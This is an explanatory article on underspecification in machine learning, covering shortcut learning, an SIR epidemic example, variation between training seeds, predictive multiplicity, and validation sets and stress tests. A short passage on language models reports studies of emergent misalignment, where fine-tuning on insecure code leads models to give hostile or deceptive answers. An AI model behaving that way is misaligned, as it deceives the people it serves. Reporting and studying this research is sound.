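# Underspecification in machine learning: what people specify through validation sets and data augmentation, and what can be automated

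## What does it mean for a learning problem to be underspecified?

Machine learning produces programs from examples. To build one that names the object in a photograph, an engineer gathers photographs that people have labelled, chooses a type of model, and runs an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The engineer then tests the model on photographs the algorithm did not use, and uses the model if its score is high enough.

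Underspecification is a weakness of this procedure. Many models can fit the examples and pass the check equally well, yet give different answers on kinds of input that appeared in neither. Small accidents of the training run can then determine which of these models the engineer gets. The name dates from 2020 in machine learning, though statisticians had noted the phenomenon since at least the 1980s. Engineers narrow the choice by adding knowledge that the examples lack, about what the model is for and which differences between inputs shouldn't matter.

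### Training, testing and shortcuts

Suppose an engineer wants a model that tells birds from cars in photographs. The trained model is a predictor, a function that takes a photograph and returns "bird" or "car". The engineer splits the labelled photographs at random into three sets. The algorithm fits the model to the training set. The engineer uses the validation set, which is not used for fitting, for model selection, which means choosing between models or settings, such as a small network and a large one. The test set is used for neither fitting nor selection, and gives a final estimate of the error rate after the engineer has made these choices. The training pipeline is the whole procedure that turns data into a predictor, including the checks the predictor must pass before anyone accepts it.

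Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A loss function scores how wrong each answer is, and the empirical risk is the average loss over the training examples. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, the empirical risk is the share of training photographs that the predictor gets wrong, and ERM means searching for the predictor with the smallest share. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) describes the usual workflow as a random split, a choice of model family, ERM on the training part, and then trial-and-error changes guided by the validation score. Every step after the split concerns performance on the collected photographs, and none involves defining what a bird is.

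The split is random, so the validation and test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs and are called in-distribution. A traffic camera's image of a pigeon at a tram stop in another city is out-of-distribution. Data may also come from several sources, and researchers call the part collected under one set of conditions, such as in one park or one hospital, an environment.

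Suppose now that the validation set holds 1,000 photographs: 490 birds among trees, 490 cars in streets, ten birds in streets and ten cars among trees. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in these data but is not what the task is about. A predictor that uses only the background gets 980 photographs right. It has learned a shortcut, a rule that relies on spurious features, works in-distribution and fails elsewhere. If someone has labelled each photograph with its subgroup (a group label), the engineer can see the failure even in this validation set, because accuracy on birds in streets is zero. That figure is the worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. Without group labels, the engineer sees only the overall accuracy of 98% and has no obvious reason to worry.

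*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a real classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could guess reasonably well from that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia.

When several predictors fit the training data equally well, whatever makes a learning method prefer one of them is its inductive bias. Geirhos and colleagues built a small example with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could classify these pictures by at least three rules, using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position. A test on similar pictures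 cannot tell the three rules apart. They trained a fully connected network, in which every unit receives every pixel. It used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the objects. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture, could not have taken this shortcut. So the type of network can determine which rule is learned, and an engineer who picked the type for speed or out of habit would have chosen the rule without noticing.

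### The definition

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a pipeline underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors with equally strong test performance. Their 2020 preprint gives the formal version. The training data come from a distribution P, and the risk R(f) of a predictor f is its average loss on fresh examples from P. The pipeline searches a family of predictors F, and F* is the subset of F whose held-out risk is the lowest, or so close to it that nobody would choose between them on the score. The pipeline is underspecified when F* has many members and the pipeline could return any of them. This is harmless if they all behave alike wherever the predictor is used, but it is a problem when they generalise differently, as a background rule and a shape rule do on pigeons at tram stops.

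Under this definition, a pipeline can be underspecified but a single trained predictor cannot. Since the pipeline includes its acceptance checks, adding a check changes the specification and may shrink F*. The definition also implies that retraining can expose underspecification, as D'Amour and colleagues showed by changing little more than the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Some later writers use the word specifically for differences between training runs. For example, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a study of medical imaging, models underspecification as the extra variance in scores between seeds. This is convenient for statistics but can miss cases, because a strong inductive bias may lead every run to the same shortcut.

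Underspecification is a different problem from a shortage of data. An algorithm with too few photographs may memorise accidents of the sample, but this will show up as a poor validation score. Members of F* have already passed this check. In the set of 1,000 photographs, the background rule scores 98%, and so does a shape rule that errs on one photograph in fifty, regardless of background. With ten million more photographs from the same source, both scores could be measured more precisely but would remain tied, even though 200,000 of the new ones would break the usual pattern. Geirhos and colleagues make the general point that shortcut opportunities do not disappear when datasets grow by orders of magnitude.

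Teney and colleagues define the underspecification gap as the difference between the information a dataset provides and the information needed to perform the task as desired. In the bird example, the missing information is that the label refers to the object's shape and that the background is irrelevant. This knowledge is specific to the task. Teney and colleagues point out that for traffic signs or medical images it can make sense to prioritise colour or texture over shape, so a learning method with a built-in preference for shape would close the gap in one problem and widen it in another.

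They also propose a way to measure the degree of underspecification. Take the largest set of models that all have low training and validation risk, and in which any two models disagree on nearly every out-of-distribution input. The degree of underspecification is the share of the model family, by volume, that this set takes up. The disagreement condition is too strong to take literally. With two possible labels, at least two of any three models must agree on each input, so no set of three could meet it. The underlying idea still holds, because the more models fit the data but disagree elsewhere, the more the result depends on things that nobody specified.

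### A worked example: forecasting an epidemic

Image classifiers have millions of adjustable numbers, which makes F* hard to picture. D'Amour and colleagues therefore also treat a model with two. The SIR model of an epidemic divides a population into the shares who are susceptible (s), infected (i) and removed (r), the last group being people who have recovered or died. It has three equations:

ds/dt = −βsi

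di/dt = βsi − i/D

dr/dt = i/D

Here β is the number of people one infected person infects per day when everyone else is still susceptible, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. A forecaster fits β and D to daily case counts from the first weeks and wants to know how bad the peak will be.

In the first weeks nearly everybody is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and the second equation becomes di/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)i. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The forecaster can estimate this rate from the case counts, but all pairs of β and D with the same rate give curves of the same shape. The height of the curve does not help much, since the forecaster rarely knows how many people carried the infection on the first day or what share of cases gets reported.

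The later course depends on a different combination, the product R₀ = βD, which is the number of people whom one case infects at the start. *Parameter estimation in the SIR model from early infections* (2020) states the contrast in terms of the recovery rate 1/D: the difference between transmission and recovery rates governs the short term, and their ratio the long term. The number of infected people stops rising when R₀s has fallen to 1. Faris (2021), in *The SIR model of an epidemic*, derives the share infected at that moment, which is 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀ if almost everyone starts out susceptible. Two illnesses with the same early growth can then look like this:

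| | Long illness | Short illness |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.35 a day | 0.75 a day |
| D | 10 days | 2 days |
| Early growth rate, β − 1/D | 0.25 a day | 0.25 a day |
| Doubling time | 2.8 days | 2.8 days |
| R₀ = βD | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Share infected at the peak | 36% | 6% |
| Share infected by the end | 97% | 58% |

In both columns, cases double every 2.8 days. If the forecaster held back some of the early days as a validation set, both pairs of values would predict those days equally well, so both belong to F*. The forecasts differ by a factor of nearly six at the peak, which is out-of-distribution.

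More early counts hardly help. In *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) simulated an epidemic with a true R₀ of 3 in a population of ten million, added noise to the daily counts, fitted the model, and repeated this a thousand times. The estimates of β and 1/D fell along a line on which their difference barely changes, and the resulting R₀ ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, even though the counts continued until more than half the population had been infected. The noise was heavy, with a standard deviation of about 32,000 cases a day, chosen for illustration. Without noise, only one pair of values would fit exactly, so the ambiguity is practical, not absolute. Melikechi and colleagues attribute it to the small difference between two such epidemics before the peak, which starts near zero and stays small while few people have caught the disease. *Parameter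 uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026) reports the same difficulty in distinguishing transmission from recovery using early new cases. In the related SEIR model, which adds an incubation stage, the recovery rate often becomes well determined only when the data reach the later phases of the epidemic, when a forecast of the peak has lost most of its use.

Information from outside the case counts, such as how long patients stay infectious, is enough to determine R₀. If g is the growth rate, the two formulas above combine into R₀ = 1 + gD. With g at 0.25 a day, R₀ is 3.5 if patients stay infectious for about ten days and 1.5 if they stay infectious for two. *Post-death Transmission of Ebola* (2014) gives a similar example for a slower epidemic. At a growth rate of 1/28 a day, infectious periods of 14, 28 and 42 days give an R₀ of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, and all three curves fit the early data equally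 well. The paper adds that the growth rate, together with information on how long after their own infection people infect others, determines R₀ uniquely. Such information comes from following patients and tracing contacts. A few dozen well-observed patients would probably be enough to tell ten days from two, but another week of national case counts would not.

### When the best score needs the wrong feature

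Not every shortcut comes from underspecification. Suppose the photographs of birds and cars were blurrier, so that the shape rule scored 95% while the background rule still scored 98%. The rules would no longer tie, and the best in-distribution predictor would have to use the background. D'Amour and colleagues treat this kind of structural conflict between the training data and the intended use as a separate failure mode, which researchers had identified earlier.

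They give the example of surgical ink, which doctors often use to mark skin lesions they find suspicious, so in past cases the ink helps predict the diagnosis. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) measured the effect on a network approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink marks. The network correctly cleared 90 of the harmless moles (84.1%) without ink, but only 49 (45.8%) with it. The researchers suggest that marked melanomas were common among the training images.

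If the ink adds information that the lesion lacks, every predictor in F* uses the ink, so choosing carefully among them won't help. The engineer has to change the data or accept a lower validation score. If the problem is underspecified, F* already contains a good predictor that scores as well on validation as the others, and the engineer only lacks a way to pick it out. It isn't clear which of these describes the ink case. When the researchers cropped the marks out of the pictures, the network classified 97.2% of the harmless moles as harmless and still detected every melanoma, which suggests that the lesion alone might have been enough. But 130 lesions is a small sample, and the training images may have been harder to classify.

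### The Rashomon effect and predictive multiplicity

The observation that many models can fit the same data equally well is older than the term underspecification. The statistician Breiman (2001) called it the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. With 30 variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a regression, and many of the resulting equations may come within 1% of the lowest error while differing on which variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He was concerned with explanation, because a scientist should hesitate to believe any one model when equally accurate models support different explanations.

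When a model makes decisions about people, disagreement between the predictions themselves matters more. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) say that a prediction problem exhibits predictive multiplicity when it admits competing models with nearly equal accuracy but conflicting predictions. In a dataset on criminal reoffending, they found that a model only 1% less accurate than the best one contradicted its predictions for over 17% of the people. Whether those people are labeled likely reoffenders depends on which of the two models is deployed.

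Predictive multiplicity concerns inputs like those in the training data, while underspecification also concerns inputs unlike them. Two predictors can agree on every photograph in the validation set and disagree only on unfamiliar ones. Teney and colleagues regard the Rashomon effect as almost a synonym of underspecification, except that it doesn't involve out-of-distribution data. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, compares the effect to a lack of identification in causal inference, where several causal models are compatible with the same observations.

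Breiman recommended averaging the competing models, which makes predictions more stable and often more accurate in-distribution. D'Amour objects that averaging contradictory causal models rarely gives the right answer. In the epidemic example, the mean of a 36% peak and a 6% peak is 21%, which is wrong for both illnesses. D'Amour instead argues for engaging more deeply with how people set up the problem, including by specifying requirements more precisely, using domain knowledge better and collecting better data.

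### Where people add what is missing

D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe underspecification as a gap between the requirements that practitioners have in mind and those that the pipeline enforces. Practitioners can write such requirements into the pipeline mainly through their choice of tests and data augmentations. They choose what goes into the validation set, and they can add a stress test, which checks one required behaviour that ordinary held-out data does not. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalises the smallest such test, which decides between two candidates that agree on everything observed so far. Data augmentations are changed copies of training examples that usually keep the original label. For example, pasting a bird onto a street and keeping the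 label "bird" trains the model towards an invariance, the property that a given change to the input leaves the output the same.

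## How differently do models with the same validation score behave?

An engineer can't list every member of F* for a deep network, but can sample a few by retraining it. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues did this with image classifiers, medical models and language models. They usually kept the data, network and settings the same and changed only the random seed, which determines things like the network's starting values and the order of the training examples. They confirmed that the retrained models had nearly equal held-out scores, and so all counted as members of F*, then put them through stress tests.

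They looked for three things in the stress-test scores. First, the scores had to vary widely, for example compared with the held-out scores. Second, they had to be unpredictable from the held-out scores, because otherwise an engineer could just keep the model with the best validation score. They measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Third, the models had to differ systematically, for instance in how they handle one kind of image, because models that only make their mistakes in random places will also get slightly different scores.

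### Image classifiers

D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On held-out photographs, the 50 models averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. They also tested the models on ImageNet-C, which contains the same held-out photographs with artificial damage such as blur. On heavily pixelated photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. An engineer could easily have ended up with a model that classified 17% or 22% of these correctly, and could not have predicted which from its accuracy on the undamaged photographs. They found no clear correlation between accuracy on the undamaged photographs and accuracy on any type of damage.

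Larger models trained on more data tend to cope better with unfamiliar images, so the spread might have disappeared with scale. To check, the researchers took Big Transfer (BiT), a larger network already trained on about 300 million images, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on ImageNet in 30 separate runs. The table gives the average accuracy of both networks, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. ObjectNet, in the last row, is a crowdsourced set of photographs of everyday objects in varied positions and settings.

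| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 runs) | BiT (30 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

BiT is much more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test, but its runs still differ far more on most of the damaged images than on ordinary ones. Its spread is a third of ResNet-50's for pixelation but more than twice ResNet-50's for contrast, perhaps because ResNet-50 gets only 9% right on the contrast test, which leaves its runs little room to differ.

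Models often disagree about individual ObjectNet photographs, even though the spread in their average scores looks small. Two ResNet-50 models gave different answers for 51% of the ObjectNet photographs, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs from the same categories. For BiT the figures were 25% and 9%. Some of the extra disagreement comes from lower accuracy on ObjectNet, because models that make more mistakes have more chances to disagree. So D'Amour and colleagues also calculated how much the scores would vary if the errors were distributed randomly among the models. The actual spread was too large to attribute to chance on ObjectNet (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50), but not on ordinary photographs (p = 0.203).

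### Medical models

D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The scores varied more on these images than on the standard test set. There were only 287 images from the new camera type, against 3,712 in the standard set, but the extra variation was still significant in a statistical test that allowed for the difference in size (p = 0.007). They also compared two of the models in detail. On the four camera types in the training data, both models' predicted probabilities of disease matched the true rates about equally well. On the new type, one model's predictions matched the true rates better than the other's, so a clinic could not have interpreted the same predicted probability in the same way for both.

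The evidence from skin images is weaker. Ten versions of a classifier for skin conditions differed more in their accuracy on some skin types than in their overall accuracy. But some skin types had few images, and small samples produce noisy scores. D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much variation chance would produce. On the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types based on how skin reacts to sunlight, the real variation was significantly larger only for type IV (p = 0.03, from 798 images). Chance could explain the variation for types II, III and V. When four groups are tested, at least one will reach p = 0.03 by chance about 11% of the time, and D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory.

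A third model predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records. D'Amour and colleagues tested 15 versions of it, with five random seeds for each of three types of network. Doctors tend to order extra blood tests, at unusual hours, for patients who need close monitoring. The timing of a test therefore helps to predict kidney injury, but it reflects one hospital's practices, which may change. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, performance fell and varied more between versions. The changes reversed many decisions in two versions that differed only in their seed, but the patients affected were mostly different in each version.

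### Gender and occupation in language models

BERT is a language model from 2018 that people fine-tune for particular tasks. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained its large version five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times, which gave 100 predictors that rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 were about equally accurate, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90 with human ratings. As a stress test, each predictor compared a sentence like "a doctor is walking" with the same sentence about a woman and about a man. If a predictor rates the man's sentence as closer, it associates doctors with men. For each predictor, the researchers then correlated these associations with the actual share of women in each occupation in the United States. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the predictors, and it was only weakly correlated with their accuracy on the original task (Spearman 0.21).

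On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5% while the correlation with real gender shares ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the seed made about as much difference as changing the model. Predictors from the same pretraining run also tended to resemble each other, especially on this task. If an engineer starts from a downloaded pretrained model, the result therefore depends partly on a seed that someone else picked.

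The validation score predicts performance on some kinds of input better than on others. On a third task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, its correlation with performance on sentences with spelling mistakes was about 0.4. It was almost unrelated to performance on sentence pairs that share many words without one implying the other (Spearman 0.07).

### The same effect in simple models

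Linear models with similar validation scores can also behave differently on other data. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. Many genetic variants occur together so regularly that one can represent a whole cluster, and geneticists usually keep one representative per cluster. The 1,000 models used different representatives. They performed about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database, but varied far more on participants the study classed as "non-British". A model's performance on one group was barely related to its performance on the other (Spearman correlation 0.135). A standard rule for choosing representatives did slightly better than random choice for the British group, but no better for the "non-British" group.

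In a mathematical analysis of a simple network, in the limit of very many units and examples, two copies with different random units have practically the same error on fresh data from the training source. But a particular small shift of the inputs roughly triples the error of one copy and hardly affects the other. The harmful shift depends on the random draw of the units, so nobody could know it before training.

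### How much of the spread is noise?

Scores also vary between seeds on ordinary test data, and people sometimes retrain a model repeatedly and keep the best run. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) argues that this is mostly useless for standard image classifiers. Jordan trained a small classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten categories. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points. But when Jordan split the test set in half, the quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points. Those runs had happened to get more of the borderline photographs in the first half right, which barely helped them on new ones. Jordan estimates that the standard deviation between runs would be 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of photographs from the same source, compared with 0.15 on the actual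 test set.

For problems with two categories, Jordan derives a simple formula for this noise. The variance of the test score between runs is about e/(2n), where e is the average error rate and n is the number of test examples. The derivation assumes that the runs are equally good and that their votes are calibrated, so that about 30% of the photographs that 30% of runs call a bird are birds. For a bird classifier with a 2% error rate and 1,000 test photographs, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, so two runs could score 97.7% and 98.3% without either being better.

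This is a good reason to distrust a spread on a small stress test, such as the one in the skin study. It also supports the view that the retrained models perform equally well in-distribution. But it can't explain the spread on pixelated photographs. ImageNet-C uses all 50,000 held-out images, and at 19.7% accuracy, independent errors would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points, whereas the observed standard deviation was 2.4 points.

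Jordan names shifted data as an exception. Across 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, the standard deviation after removing noise was 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet, 0.179 on ObjectNet and 0.257 on a set of sketches. Jordan does not know why the variation grows. The differences are still modest, because it would take about 50 runs to find a pair more than one point apart on the sketches. How much the seed matters evidently depends on the kind of shift, and pixelation seems to be an especially bad case.

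The other exception is unstable training. When Jordan fine-tuned BERT-large on a small dataset, the runs differed by about two points even in-distribution, so some were worse than others. Researchers who study underspecification therefore have to check that held-out scores are equal before comparing anything else.

Fixing the random seed would make a result repeatable but no less arbitrary. Jordan multiplied one weight in an untrained network by 1.001, then trained the altered and unaltered networks for 128 passes through the data. They disagreed on 5.14% of test photographs, almost the same as the 5.19% for two networks trained with different seeds.

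### Newer evidence from speech recognition

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recogniser built on a language model with six random seeds, using 460 hours of recorded audiobooks. The word error rate varied by only 0.04 points between seeds on held-out audiobooks, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The seed that did best on audiobooks did worst on Common Voice.

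All six runs started from the same weights, so the seed could affect the results only through the order of the examples and through dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Most of the variation remained when dropout was turned off, which suggests that the order of the examples was the main cause, although the researchers did not control every source of randomness in the hardware.

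They also enlarged their test set of accented speech from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings. The margin of error for a single run became nine times narrower, but the spread between seeds hardly changed, whereas sampling noise would have shrunk considerably. In a separate test set with information about the speakers, the error rate for Black speakers, who had the highest error rate of any ethnic group, varied by 4.68 points depending on the seed. A company that trained the system only once would see one value from this range and might attribute it to its method rather than to the seed.

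Using a language model four times as large reduced the differences between seeds but did not remove them. Three seeds differed by 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice, though three runs usually cover a narrower range than six. Training on 960 hours of more varied recordings also reduced the differences between seeds on most fairness measures, but going from 100 to 460 hours of clean audiobooks increased the variation.

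### Language models trained with different seeds

Results for language models are more mixed. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes up to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was largely stable across seeds, except in two runs whose training had visibly gone wrong. Agreement between seeds on individual questions was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gender bias scores varied widely, which the researchers attributed to unreliable benchmarks. That explanation casts some doubt on D'Amour and colleagues' finding that five BERT copies differed more on a stereotype benchmark than the top six models on its public leaderboard did.

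Fine-tuned models with about the same accuracy can give different answers to individual questions. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large on 13 tasks, using five random seeds. On the task of judging whether two questions meant the same thing, accuracy was about 92% for every seed, but any two runs disagreed on 4% of the pairs. On a small dataset about causes and effects, they disagreed on almost a third of the examples.

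The evidence that most closely matches the definition of underspecification comes from reward models, which predict which of several answers people would prefer. Developers use them in post-training, the stage that shapes a language model's behaviour after pretraining. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports on 25 reward models with nearly equal in-distribution accuracy. When two of them with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. A language model trained to score well with one would therefore learn somewhat different behaviour from a language model trained with the other. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) likewise found that ten reward models trained on the same preference data disagreed, and that their scores differed by more than a constant offset.

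A model's safety can also depend on the seed, though usually only in degree. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that fine-tuning made models more harmful in every case, but how much more depended partly on the seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code starts to give hostile or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned 12 open models with two seeds each. Two models became significantly misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one. All three also became somewhat worse with the other seed, though not by a statistically significant amount, so the two seeds differed only in degree. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, lost 0.99 points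 on a ten-point scale with one seed and 2.06 with the other. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found no meaningful differences between runs with different learning schedules. The largest gap between runs shrank as the researchers collected more answers, as one would expect from noise.

Some behaviours hardly vary between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers trained a language model to reason in Greek, using three random seeds. With every seed, the model reasoned entirely in Greek and at similar length. But the share of responses that lacked the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%, and accuracy varied so much that the researchers had to abandon five conclusions they had already written down. Because accuracy varied, the runs did not have the same validation score, and an ordinary validation set would have exposed the problem.

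*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) measured 32 cognitive biases, such as giving different answers when the same choice is worded differently. The fine-tuning seed had a small effect on these biases. Models with the same pretraining had similar biases even after fine-tuning on different data, which is consistent with the BERT experiments, where models clustered by pretraining run.

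### Claims that one method beats another

Variation between seeds also affects research, because papers often compare one run of a new method with one run of an old one. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, from November 2025, estimates how often such comparisons in medical imaging favor the worse method. Its simulations add the variance between seeds to the usual uncertainty from a limited number of test patients. With a standard deviation of one point between seeds, a claim of superiority is reasonably safe only when the lead is more than three points.

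Testing on more patients doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. If each method's score has a standard deviation of one point across runs, the difference between two methods has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points. A one-point lead would then favor the worse method about 24% of the time. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty only by training each method several times.

The one-point figure may be too high. It comes from studies with 16 to 188 test cases, and by Jordan's argument, some of the variation in such small test sets is noise that would disappear with more patients. According to the paper, overall variation should be smaller in larger datasets, but variation within subgroups could remain substantial.

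Choosing the seed that did best on a stress test is also unreliable, because it may not do best on another test. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examined mathematical guarantees that small changes to an image won't change a model's answer. For a dataset of handwritten digits, the seeds with the strongest guarantees on one test set also had strong guarantees on a second. For images of frost on Mars, the correlation between the seeds' results on the two test sets was as low as 31%.

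### Why retraining gives only a lower bound

Once researchers have allowed for noise, the differences they find between seeds are a lower bound on the differences within F*, because changing the seed reaches only the predictors that one training procedure tends to produce. Engineers also choose the optimisation algorithm, the learning rate, the number of examples per step and how to represent the data, often out of habit. D'Amour and colleagues conjecture that varying these choices together would reveal a far larger F*.

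A small spread in behaviour between runs is therefore hard to interpret. The data may have determined the behaviour, or every run may have learned the same shortcut. For example, the fully connected network that distinguished stars from moons by their position would probably do so with any seed.

The kidney model shows that retraining with different seeds can miss predictors in F*. The two versions that D'Amour and colleagues examined most closely both relied on the time of day, to different degrees. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers removed the time from the inputs and retrained the model, and its held-out performance stayed the same. F* therefore contained a predictor that could not use the time of day. They found it by deciding that the time should not matter, and could not have found it by changing only the seed.

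## What does a validation set specify?

Model selection is part of the training pipeline, so the validation set helps define the task. It contains certain examples in certain proportions, and the engineer scores models on them with a metric that treats some mistakes as worse than others, or all as equal. The engineer then selects the model that scores best on these examples under this metric, whether or not it does what they intended.

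### How the weights decide the winner

Suppose that 95% of the photographs of birds and cars have the usual background, with birds among trees and cars in streets. A model that uses only the background gets just these photographs right, so it scores 95%. A model that uses shape scores 93% on any background. Ordinary validation therefore favors the background model, and a larger validation set makes this result more certain. With 1,000 photographs, the shape model would score higher by chance about 3% of the time, and with 10,000 it would almost never do so.

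Now suppose the engineer calculates accuracy separately for usual and unusual backgrounds and takes the plain average. The background model scores (100% + 0%)/2 = 50%, and the shape model still scores 93%. The engineer now chooses the shape model instead, although the models and photographs are the same. If usual backgrounds get a weight of w, the background model scores w, so the shape model scores higher whenever w is below 93%.

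The photographs don't determine w, so someone has to decide that backgrounds shouldn't matter, mark which photographs are unusual, and choose how much those photographs count. Equal weights aren't always right. If the classifier will only run on the camera that took these photographs, and nothing in the scene will change, 95% is the correct weight and the background model will make fewer mistakes. An engineer who uses ordinary validation also chooses a weight, usually without thinking about it, by accepting the proportions in the collected photographs.

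Reweighting makes the score noisier. Among 1,000 photographs, only 50 have unusual backgrounds, and each now counts 19 times as much as a usual one. An accuracy of 93% measured on 50 photographs has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. This estimate is precise enough to reject the background model, but not to choose between two shape models whose accuracies differ by two points.

The measure matters as well as the weights. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) compares saved versions of one language model by accuracy and by perplexity, which depends on how much probability the model gives to the correct answers. The paper reports that the version with the best out-of-distribution accuracy had some of the worst out-of-distribution perplexity, so an engineer would have chosen different versions under the two measures.

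Researchers mostly let the way the data were collected determine the proportions. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examined 200 papers from leading conferences on computer vision and language processing. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 175 used in-distribution test data and only 53 used any other kind. It also points out that anyone who relies on a single accuracy figure assumes, among other things, that all errors are equally bad and that the test data resemble the conditions of use. An overall error rate counts missing a pedestrian on the pavement the same as missing one who is crossing the road.

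### Stress tests and contracts

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al.) describes requirements for a model as contracts, a term from earlier work by Jacovi and colleagues. A contract is an explicit statement of how a predictor should behave, specific enough for a test to show that the predictor violates it. Ordinary validation tests the contract that average error will stay about the same on new data from the same source. A model can satisfy this contract and still violate another, such as that the background does not affect the answer. The paper distinguishes stratified, shifted and contrastive stress tests, and each requires its writers to know different things.

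A stratified test splits an ordinary test set by some feature and compares the scores of the parts. For the bird classifier, the parts could be the four combinations of object and background. The tester has to suspect that the feature matters and label it for every example. If the classifier fails on birds photographed at dusk and nobody has recorded the time of day, stratifying by background won't reveal the problem.

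In a shifted test, the tester measures average performance on data that differ from the training data in a chosen way. The tester can alter ordinary inputs, as in the blurred photographs of ImageNet-C, or collect new ones, such as the retinal images from an unfamiliar camera. The test needs no group labels, but it requires a good guess about how conditions will change after deployment. The tester must also check that altered inputs still have the same correct answer, since enough blur would make a bird unrecognisable to anyone.

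Contrastive tests compare a model's answers to different versions of the same input, which can reveal changes that don't show up in average accuracy. Suppose a model classifies 93 of 100 photographs correctly, and 93 again after the backgrounds are swapped. Its answers could have changed on as many as 14 photographs, if the seven it got wrong before are now right and seven others are now wrong. The tester needs to know how each change to the input should affect the answer, but often doesn't need to know the correct answer. For example, if the background shouldn't matter but swapping it changes the model's answer from "bird" to "car", at least one of those answers must be wrong.

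In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues presented CheckList, a method and software tool for writing such tests for language models. The tester fills in a grid. Its rows are capabilities, such as handling negation or recognising names, and its columns are three types of test. For a model that judges whether a review is positive, they could look like this:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers. The model should call "I didn't love the food" negative.
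- An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as replacing the name of one city with another.
- A directional expectation test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding a complaint to a review should not make the model's judgement more positive.

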